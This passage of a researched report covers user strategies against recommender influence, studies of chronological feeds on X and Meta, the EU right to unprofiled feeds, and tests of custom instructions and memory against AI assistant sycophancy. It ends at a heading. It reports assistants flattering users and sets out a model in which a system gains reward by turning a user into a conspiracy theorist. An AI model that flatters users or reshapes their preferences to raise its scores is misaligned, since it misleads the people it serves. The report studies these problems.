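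The side effects were small too. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced a relevant one. But Baumann and Mendler-Dünner chose the groups at random, whereas real fans of an artist probably have similar playlists. A live service might also detect the campaign or change its model.

Larger groups can be harder to organise. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that collective action works less well when members carry out the plan inconsistently, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than a large, careless one. For cases where several groups act on the same system at once, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on a group's influence that the group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes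 and strategies. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action.

### Boosting what a system overlooks

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova and colleagues study groups that try to help other users. On TikTok, for example, people have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these authors. Many recommenders predict what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people. Fedorova and colleagues model this as a table of users and items, from which the system keeps only the strongest patterns. If a small group's tastes differ completely from the majority's, the system may discard those tastes and recommend popular items to everyone.

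Majority users can prevent this by interacting with a niche item they don't want. They have to interact with it enough for the system to keep the pattern, but not so much that it treats them as fans of the item. Under the model's conditions, the item's real fans then get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform can benefit too, even if users mean the campaign as a protest, because they interact with more content.

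The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend books, then retrained it as if 80% of the users interested in the most popular books had each added a book by one of ten overlooked authors. Among test users who had listed Allan Stratton's book, the share to whom the model recommended it rose from only 10% before the campaign to at least 90% afterwards. Recommendations also improved for the other nine authors, and overall accuracy barely changed.

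The main weakness of this test is its 80% participation rate. Fedorova and colleagues expect smaller campaigns to work too, but they didn't test any. In their survey, only 32 of 100 people said they had ever tried to influence what other people see. The results for individual authors are also imprecise, since each is based on only 10 to 26 test users.

### A better feed does not mean protected preferences

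These campaigns try to change what other people see, so they don't protect the participants' own preferences. They can even influence those other people. A listener who is recommended a song because 60 fans coordinated their playlists has no more say over that recommendation than over one the platform chose to promote.

Individual strategies are meant to improve a person's own feed. The models by Haupt and colleagues and by Shirali treat people's tastes as fixed, so a strategy succeeds if the recommendations match what a person already likes. These models can't show whether strategic behaviour stops a system from changing people's tastes. Strategic behaviour might even change tastes itself, if someone who keeps watching football to avoid make-up videos comes to like football.

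*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports YouTube experiments in which brief exposure to one-sided recommendations had little effect on polarisation. Changing a feed for a short time may therefore do little to protect political opinions, because the feed was doing little to change them over that period.

Strategic behaviour may also protect preferences that the system helped to create. A viewer who has gradually come to enjoy celebrity news because of their feed might skip an interesting science video to keep getting celebrity clips. The strategy would work as intended, but it would reinforce the feed's earlier influence. A platform or assistant that learned from the skip would also underestimate the viewer's interest in science.

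## Switching to an unpersonalised feed

Turning personalisation off seems simpler than steering a personalised feed, which takes continual effort. In 2023, users of X could switch from the "For you" tab, where an algorithm chose and ordered the posts, to the "Following" tab, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Switching removed the algorithm's ranking and its suggestions from accounts the user didn't follow. It didn't change which accounts the user followed, their habits, or any opinions they had picked up from the feed.

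Some services have no obvious unpersonalised alternative. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that chronological order makes little sense for YouTube, Netflix or Spotify. European TikTok users who turn personalisation off see videos that are popular in their region, according to Social Media Today. That feed does not adapt to individual viewers, but it can still push everyone in the region towards the same celebrity.

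### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. The users also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

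This doesn't show that the algorithm had no influence, because the participants had already been using it, in some cases probably for years. Suppose it had moved a woman's views on immigration by 5 points before the experiment began. If she keeps those views, she will give the same survey answers whether or not she switches to the chronological feed. The same would be true if the algorithm had never influenced her. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to study people who aren't yet using the algorithm. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers who later studied such people on X, says in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that earlier work "had only tested one direction".

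The effects of the changes in content may also have partly cancelled out. Less incivility could make people warmer towards their opponents, while more untrustworthy political content could have the opposite effect.

### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions in the summer of 2023 with 4,965 active US users of X. Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and completing the final survey. A smaller group ran a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of them were using the feed they had been assigned.

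The table shows the effects in percentage points. The middle column compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The last column compares people who switched the algorithm off with people who kept it on.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2* | −1.6 |
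| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

Switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction, though the size of each shift is uncertain. The interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and from 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. An index of all the questions about policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is a firmer result.

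After the algorithm was switched off, the index rose by 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. A full reversal of the algorithm's effect would have lowered it by about 0.12. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives an interval from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.06. Seven weeks without the algorithm therefore seem to have undone at most about a quarter of the effect of seven weeks with it, assuming both groups respond to the algorithm in the same way.

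Neither switch detectably changed people's party loyalties or affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one. The estimates were close to zero in both directions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change within weeks.

A more targeted change to the feed did affect feelings about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. A chronological feed doesn't single out hostile posts, so it may leave much of their influence in place.

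The shifts in opinion on X seem to have come mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably. The results also come from one platform in one summer, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Donald Trump. Another platform's algorithm might push opinions in a different direction or have no political effect, and X may have changed its own algorithm since.

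### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies largely in the accounts people follow. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each participant would see under each setting. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on.

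Suppose Dana uses the chronological feed and follows 30 accounts that each post once a day. None of them belongs to a political activist. She switches the algorithm on, sees posts from activists she has never heard of, and follows three of them. Each posts five times a day. When she returns to the chronological feed, the algorithm's suggestions disappear, but she still follows the three activists. They now supply 15 of the 45 posts in her feed each day, or a third, up from none before she tried the algorithm.

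Participants' feeds showed a similar pattern. After seven weeks, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds, including those of people who were using the algorithm at the time. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had not. The estimate is imprecise (interval 2.6 to 15.5 points) because few participants ran the extension.

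Opinions can also last without reinforcement from the feed. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky has no particular reason to trust him again just because they see fewer critical posts. In the experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, the effect of defaults similarly lasted even after people learned about the defaults.

Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Nature Asia's press release about the study, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but this is an inference from two separate groups, one that switched the algorithm on and another that switched it off.

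The two groups differed before the experiment. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older, and more of them had a college degree (63%, against 56% on the algorithmic feed). Adjusting for such differences did not change the results. But people who choose a chronological feed may also, for example, care more about control and react differently to what they see. A direct test would put chronological users on the algorithmic feed for some weeks and then switch a random half back.

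People who switched the algorithm on also ended up with opinions similar to those of its long-term users. For example, 25.2% of them considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of long-term users and 19.6% of people who stayed on the chronological feed. If the groups are otherwise comparable, most of the algorithm's effect on these opinions may occur within weeks, which would leave little time to prevent it.

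### Unfollowing, resetting and leaving

If the influence persists through followed accounts, Dana should gain more from unfollowing the three activists than from changing her feed setting. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers gave X users incentives to unfollow highly partisan influencers. The users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. They also engaged with more accurate news, became more satisfied with their feeds, and used the platform as much as before.

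The improvement may be smaller than the percentage suggests. For someone who rates the other party at 20 out of 100, a 23.5% improvement is less than 5 points. Still, this is good evidence that people can partly reverse an influence after years on a platform by giving up only a few accounts.

People rarely unfollow accounts unprompted. *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders* (Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, 2024) tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Over six months, followers cut only 0.52% of these ties per month. At that rate, about 94% of the ties would remain after a year. If Dana unfollowed activists at the same rate, she would have an 83% chance of still following all three a year later.

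Software can hide posts without the user having to unfollow anyone. In Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues' *The Elite Effect* (2026), an app removed political leaders' posts from participants' X timelines. This made participants less susceptible to misinformation and less likely to share content from unreliable sources. But it also hid statements from elected politicians that people may have good reason to read.

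Users can also reset their profile, which clears what the system has learned from their past behaviour. This could help someone whose feed has filled up with betting videos, but the system may soon learn the same interests again. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok's feed adapted quickly to new interests, and rejected topics sometimes returned once accounts started watching them again. If a reset keeps the list of followed accounts, Dana would still be following the three activists.

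Leaving a platform removes the ranking, the suggestions and the followed accounts together. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold. The contrast with Meta's chronological feed fits the idea that followed accounts matter. But people who deactivate Facebook also lose posts from their friends and spend their time differently, so it is unclear from these experiments which change affected their politics.

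A diversified feed may give users an alternative to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or no feed at all. In an eight-week experiment on the social network Bluesky, researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one designed to be more diverse. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

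### The option that EU law requires

In the European Union, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38*, requires very large platforms to offer a version of each of their recommender systems without profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to assess things such as someone's interests. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, written when the law was still a proposal, noted that a strict reading might exclude even Twitter's chronological feed, because users have to tell the system whom they want to follow.

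Article 27 also requires that users be able to reach such options directly and easily from the part of the platform where the content appears, but in practice this has often been difficult. DSA Observatory's *Platforms still use manipulative design despite DSA rules* reports limited access to unprofiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat.

Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram brought back the profiled feed whenever users reopened the app or moved between its sections. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to opt out at least 3,650 times a year. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in the Netherlands over this. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that resetting the feed led to "choice fatigue" and ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices.

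Meta changed the apps in January 2026, but about 4% of users still didn't have the new version in mid-March. That month, an appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By August, Meta appeared to be complying with all the court's orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). The company has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that a ruling in its favour could bring back the version that users see in the rest of the EU.

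An opt-out can also fail if the platform keeps building a profile in the background, ready to use when the user switches back. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) address this by limiting the personal data platforms should collect while someone is using the unprofiled option. Under the guidelines, platforms should also present both options equally and not nudge people towards profiling.

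It isn't clear how many people use these options. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to an unprofiled feed. Fabbri considers it an open question whether people will use greater control once they have it.

Surveys give only weak evidence of how many people would switch. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, about 20% of whom said they would opt out of personalised recommendations. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* gives a much higher figure, but people who want platforms to turn profiling off may not intend to change a setting themselves. Many people may not know they have the right to opt out. The Central European Digital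 Media Observatory (CEDMO) found that only about a fifth of people in nine European countries had heard of the Digital Services Act.

In the X experiment, 24% of participants had already chosen the chronological feed before the study began, which is better evidence of what people do. But the participants were active American users, and X put the option in a tab beside the main feed. Use is probably lower where people have to search through menus to find the setting.

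The results from X suggest that an unprofiled feed protects people best if they choose it before the algorithm has influenced their opinions and the accounts they follow. For many people, that means choosing it when they open an account. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes the setup screens that new YouTube users saw in February 2026. The screens let people choose not to save their viewing history, and warned that this would make recommendations less tailored. They didn't mention that people could get recommendations without profiling, or that turning the history off was the only way to do so.

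## Custom instructions, fresh chats and memory settings in AI assistants

Users of AI assistants can limit the information an assistant draws on and tell it how to answer. They have no obvious equivalent of a chronological feed, because the assistant writes every answer in response to what they have typed. Most of what people try aims to reduce sycophancy, so most of the evidence is about how readily an assistant agrees with its user.

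### Three ways an assistant adapts

An assistant can adapt to a user through the current conversation, stored memory and training. Suppose Ruth wants to leave her job and open a bakery, and asks an assistant whether to take out a loan. The model receives her question along with the rest of the chat, including a message saying she was sure the bakery would succeed. The assistant may also have saved a note, months ago, that Ruth has a gift for business. The company may have trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward agreement. Each of these makes the assistant more likely to tell Ruth to take out the loan.

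ChatGPT forms memories when users ask it to remember something or when the system picks out details by itself, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, explain that assistants increasingly store memories as text and insert them at the start of later conversations, so the model receives the note about Ruth's gift for business before her question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, mention that Google's Gemini can also draw on a user's web searches, and Meta's assistant on their Facebook and Instagram activity.

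| What the user does | Current conversation | Stored memory | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks neutrally, or asks for criticism | Changes it | Stays | Stays |
| Writes custom instructions | Adds to every chat | Stays | Stays |
| Opens a new chat | Clears it | Stays | Stays |
| Opens a temporary chat or borrows an account | Clears it | Leaves the user's own out | Stays |
| Deletes memories | Stays | Clears it | Stays |
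| Switches to another company's model | Clears it | Leaves it behind | Replaces it |

Training is the hardest of the three for a user to change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ruth can press thumbs-down on a flattering answer, but her ratings would be a tiny part of such data and could only affect a later version of the model. In practice, she has to switch models to get different training.

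### What people say they do

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or custom instructions to reduce sycophancy.

Some users were pleased with the results. One had set ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors, and reported that it now did both. But the study also attributes to this user a comment about switching to Grok, so the fix may not have been enough. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes someone who adjusted their instructions for several weeks before the flattery fell to a tolerable level. This paper analyses the same posts as the first, so it isn't independent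 evidence.

Other users changed how they asked questions. One said that if you tell ChatGPT you felt unwell after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, it will put you off bananas. Asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas gets a more balanced answer, because the question doesn't reveal what you suspect. Similarly, Ruth could ask about the main risks of borrowing to open a bakery without mentioning that the bakery is hers.

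People also looked for an assistant that had no information about them. One writer used a partner's account, which had no memory of the writer's book, to ask for an expert evaluation of what worked and what didn't. Others compared several chatbots. One user showed Claude and Gemini to people who relied on ChatGPT, and watched them paste each chatbot's answers into the others.

Many attempts to change how chatbots respond failed. Some Reddit users felt that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent, and stopped using AI for anything emotional. Others gave up on changing it and learned to skip over the compliments. Bo and colleagues interviewed 24 students, two of whom said they always asked chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Some students described repeatedly asking "are you sure?" to little effect. One had rewritten ChatGPT's custom instructions to put honesty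 before validation, without success, and concluded that chatbots "seem deeply programmed to validate". Three students were trying to rely less on AI.

In the Reddit discussions, positive feelings about ChatGPT's agreeable behaviour were about as common as negative ones (10.0% and 9.5%, again by a rough count of words). Some people said its validation had helped them through trauma or isolation. For them, telling ChatGPT to be more critical could take away something they value.

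These reports show what people try, but they are weak evidence of what works, because people who post about sycophancy have noticed it and many users don't. Bo and colleagues ran an experiment in which 24 students each used two chatbots, one far more sycophantic than the other. Seventeen either noticed no difference or described one that had nothing to do with agreement. Some thought the sycophantic chatbot had given them worse answers because they had asked it worse questions.

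Users may also mistake a change in tone for a change in judgement. One Reddit user found that writing "Be" instead of "You are" in the settings made ChatGPT sound like a robot, but an assistant that sounds robotic can still approve of a bad plan. A better check is to submit a plan known to be bad. Another user did this with deliberately weak startup ideas, and ChatGPT endorsed them.

### How well instructions work

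Controlled tests show that instructions can greatly reduce sycophancy, at least in recent models. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who pushed an assistant for a particular answer over five messages. In one scenario, a person anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. Another model judged whether the assistant had given in, praised the user too much or otherwise changed its answer to suit the user. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), eight models failed 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 scenarios.

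The researchers then wrote a prompt with instructions for the assistant to hold its position under pressure, keep its conclusions in proportion to the evidence and respond warmly to what the user had shared. They tested the prompt on four models.

| Model | Sycophantic with ordinary prompt | Sycophantic with tuned prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% | 61% |
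| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% | 56% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% | 49% |

These results are probably better than most users would get. The researchers tuned the prompt by hand to the same rules they used for scoring, so they don't offer it as a general fix. They also used a system prompt, which may affect the model more than a line in a user's settings. The conversations were too short to show whether the effect would last for weeks. But the researchers chose scenarios likely to provoke sycophancy, so it may be less common in everyday use, with or without the prompt.

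A stricter prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy further, to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra and 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it often made the answers cold. For example, a team leader might be upset that a colleague missed a deadline and suspect that the delay was deliberate. A good answer explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent and acknowledges the frustration. In 110 scenarios testing for such acknowledgement, the strict prompt raised Gemini's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. With the tuned prompt, no model failed more than two of the 110. A user who writes only "be accurate" may therefore get answers that ignore their feelings, and may go back to the flattering version.

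With both the ordinary and the strict prompt, the judge never found a model refusing to change its position when the user supplied good evidence.

Switching models can reduce sycophancy as much as writing instructions. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of scenarios with the ordinary prompt, about the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash with the tuned prompt. But Grok was also the coldest model under the ordinary prompt, failing 26.4% of the scenarios that called for acknowledgement.

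Short instructions can backfire. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models yes-or-no questions about debatable topics, such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a remark that the claim was true or that it was false, without giving any reason, and compared the answers:

score = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

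If a model answers yes to 60% of questions when the user leans towards yes and to 30% when the user leans towards no, the score is log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. A score of zero means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

The researchers then told the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users, did so more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved but remained somewhat sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.6 improved in the same way according to the paper's results section, but over-corrected according to its discussion. The instruction helped least when users sounded certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

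A more detailed prompt, with five steps and ten worked examples, was more effective. One step asked what the model would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. When users sounded certain, Llama's score fell to 0.06, meaning it answered yes only about 15% more often to users who leaned toward yes. However, Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku contradicted users even more than before. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet evidence for or against a claim, its answers still reflected that evidence.

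The two studies differ in ways that could explain why instructions worked so much better in *FIGS*. Its prompts were more detailed, its models were newer, and they could explain their answers, whereas Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only one-word answers with the short instruction. The five-step prompt may have helped partly because it let the models reason. Ruth could run a simple test of her own by asking about the loan in two separate temporary chats, once as someone eager to borrow and once as someone inclined not to. If the advice changes with her attitude, it reflects how the assistant responds to her much more than the merits of the loan.

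### What memory and long chats add

Jain and colleagues tested how an assistant's knowledge of its user affects its sycophancy. Over two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot an average of about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a memory profile summarising it. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the narrator had done something wrong.

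| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Profiles raised agreement far more than full histories did in three of the models, possibly because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction may have had more effect than the information about the student.

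Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. A long chat may make some models more agreeable even if the user reveals nothing personal, which is a reason to open a new one. *FIGS* gives this advice some support, since 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the assistant's first reply. But the simulated users kept pushing in later messages, so the pressure may have mattered more than the length of the chat.

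On average, chat history did not bring the model's explanations of policy issues closer to students' own political views. But it did when the model could infer those views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale compared with cases where the model could not infer them at all. Keeping political opinions out of a chat may therefore do more to keep explanations impartial than keeping the chat short.

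Other tests found larger effects of memory. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that contained factual errors connected to a user's interests. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting these errors, but it scored between 38 and 44 with four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. The systems retrieved memories even for unrelated questions, and after adjusting for length, models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question.

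In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief, identity or claim of expertise might bias the answer. The median failure rate was about 98%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was sycophantic. Turning memory off substantially reduced the failures. However, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence depends on the role the model plays.

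Clearing memory should therefore help some users much more than others, depending on the model. By Jain and colleagues' figures, removing a memory profile would reduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by about 60%, from about 75% of cases to 30%. GPT 4.1 Mini's would fall by only 18%, from about 89% to 73%, because that model is usually sycophantic even without a profile. GPT 5.1's might not change at all. These figures are a rough guide to commercial products, whose memory features the researchers couldn't test directly.

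Users may also reveal the same information again after clearing an assistant's memory. If Ruth deletes the note about her gift for business and later mentions that gift, the assistant may save it again. If the assistant also draws on old chats or her search history, deleting the note won't remove those.

Limiting an assistant's memory also removes useful information. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving models only the memories that closely matched the question. With a strict filter, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. They got a better balance with a prompt that told models to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. A user could put similar wording in custom instructions, or delete saved notes about their opinions and talents while keeping useful ones, such as a note about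 a nut allergy.

Some people may not miss personalised answers if they turn memory off. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared answers written with and without access to personal memories. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of cases and the one without in 41.9%. With a prompt designed to make the model personalise more aggressively, they preferred the answer without memory in 49.3% of cases.

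### From a less flattering answer to a less influenced user

All these tests of instructions and memory measured what the assistant wrote. A limited search found no trial in which people changed their own instructions or memory settings and researchers then measured whether their views changed less. The closest is probably the relationship-advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues, but the researchers, not the participants, decided whether the chatbot had a memory.

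There is some evidence that a less sycophantic assistant is better for its users. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, novice students trying to fix faulty machine-learning programs spent 47% of their time following unhelpful advice when they used a sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% when they used a less sycophantic one. The less sycophantic chatbot also reduced their confidence in wrong beliefs, which the sycophantic one did not. Students who often used chatbots suffered less from the sycophancy but were no better at noticing it.

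An ordinary user couldn't get the same result by changing a setting. The researchers had given the correct solutions to another model, which identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. A user can write custom instructions asking an assistant to correct mistakes, but can't tell it what the mistakes are. Even though the less sycophantic chatbot had this information, one student dismissed a correct warning from it and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

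If users trust an assistant more after telling it to be honest, its flattery may also fall more than its influence. Suppose the assistant endorses Ruth's plans in six conversations out of ten, and each endorsement raises her confidence by 5 points, an average of 3 points per conversation. She then tells it to be critical, and it endorses them in only two out of ten. Because she now believes its praise is earned, each endorsement raises her confidence by 10 points, an average of 2 per conversation. The assistant's flattery has fallen by two thirds, but its influence has fallen by only one third. No experiment has tested whether people react this way.

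Instructions could also remove a useful warning sign. Several of the students said an overly agreeable tone made them suspicious of a chatbot's answer, and one would prefer a rude chatbot. An instruction that removes the compliments but not the agreement would make a bad answer harder for these users to recognise.

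## Why learning from feedback can reward changing the user

Custom instructions and memory settings do not change an assistant's training. In training, developers often score a system's outputs with a reward function, a rule that turns outcomes into numbers, and adjust the system to raise its scores. Many of these scores are based on users' clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise its scores by giving people what they want, and it may also be able to do so by changing what they want.

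Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, the user who wanted help to eat well. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Alice would be more satisfied if the assistant soothed her health worries than if it constantly encouraged her to eat healthily, so it would soothe them and support her unhealthy eating. She would end up truly satisfied, and her feedback would make the assistant look successful.

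### A model in which people can change

Developers usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function and that the person's behaviour or feedback reveals it. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender in live use, states that "user feedback signals directly reflect real user preferences". Training the recommender on these signals raised time spent in the app by about 0.3% in one live test. That gain doesn't show whether the recommendations fitted people's tastes better or changed those tastes.

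The standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and a single reward function. The system looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
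- Θ, the possible states of the person, where each state θ includes anything that affects how they judge outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world s and person θ into world s′ and person θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state θ would give to that step

The transition rule T lets one action change the person as well as the world. Because the person's scores can then change too, somebody has to decide which scores count. Two possible objectives, each added up over H steps from t = 0 to t = H − 1, are:

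real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Real-time reward scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows this objective, since each click reflects the person's preferences when they click. Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person started with. A developer who learns someone's preferences once and then trains a system to satisfy them is roughly using initial reward.

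### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
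| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see it, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory it shows Bob, because he is still his natural self when he sees it. It gains 100 points for each one after that.

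| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over more than two steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly opposed to becoming one. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where there are two possible reward functions, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the change in the person can't be reversed. If changing the person eventually allows a higher average reward per step than any policy that leaves them unchanged, changing them is the best policy over a long enough period.

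To conclude from his scores that this outcome makes Bob better off, we have to assume that the scores are accurate, that we can add them over time, and that 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. Philosophers dispute the last two assumptions. Each version of Bob might also exaggerate his scores to get his way.

The same numbers can describe influence that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energised and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. A system that has only the numbers can't distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, so it can't determine which influence is acceptable.

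### Locking in preferences

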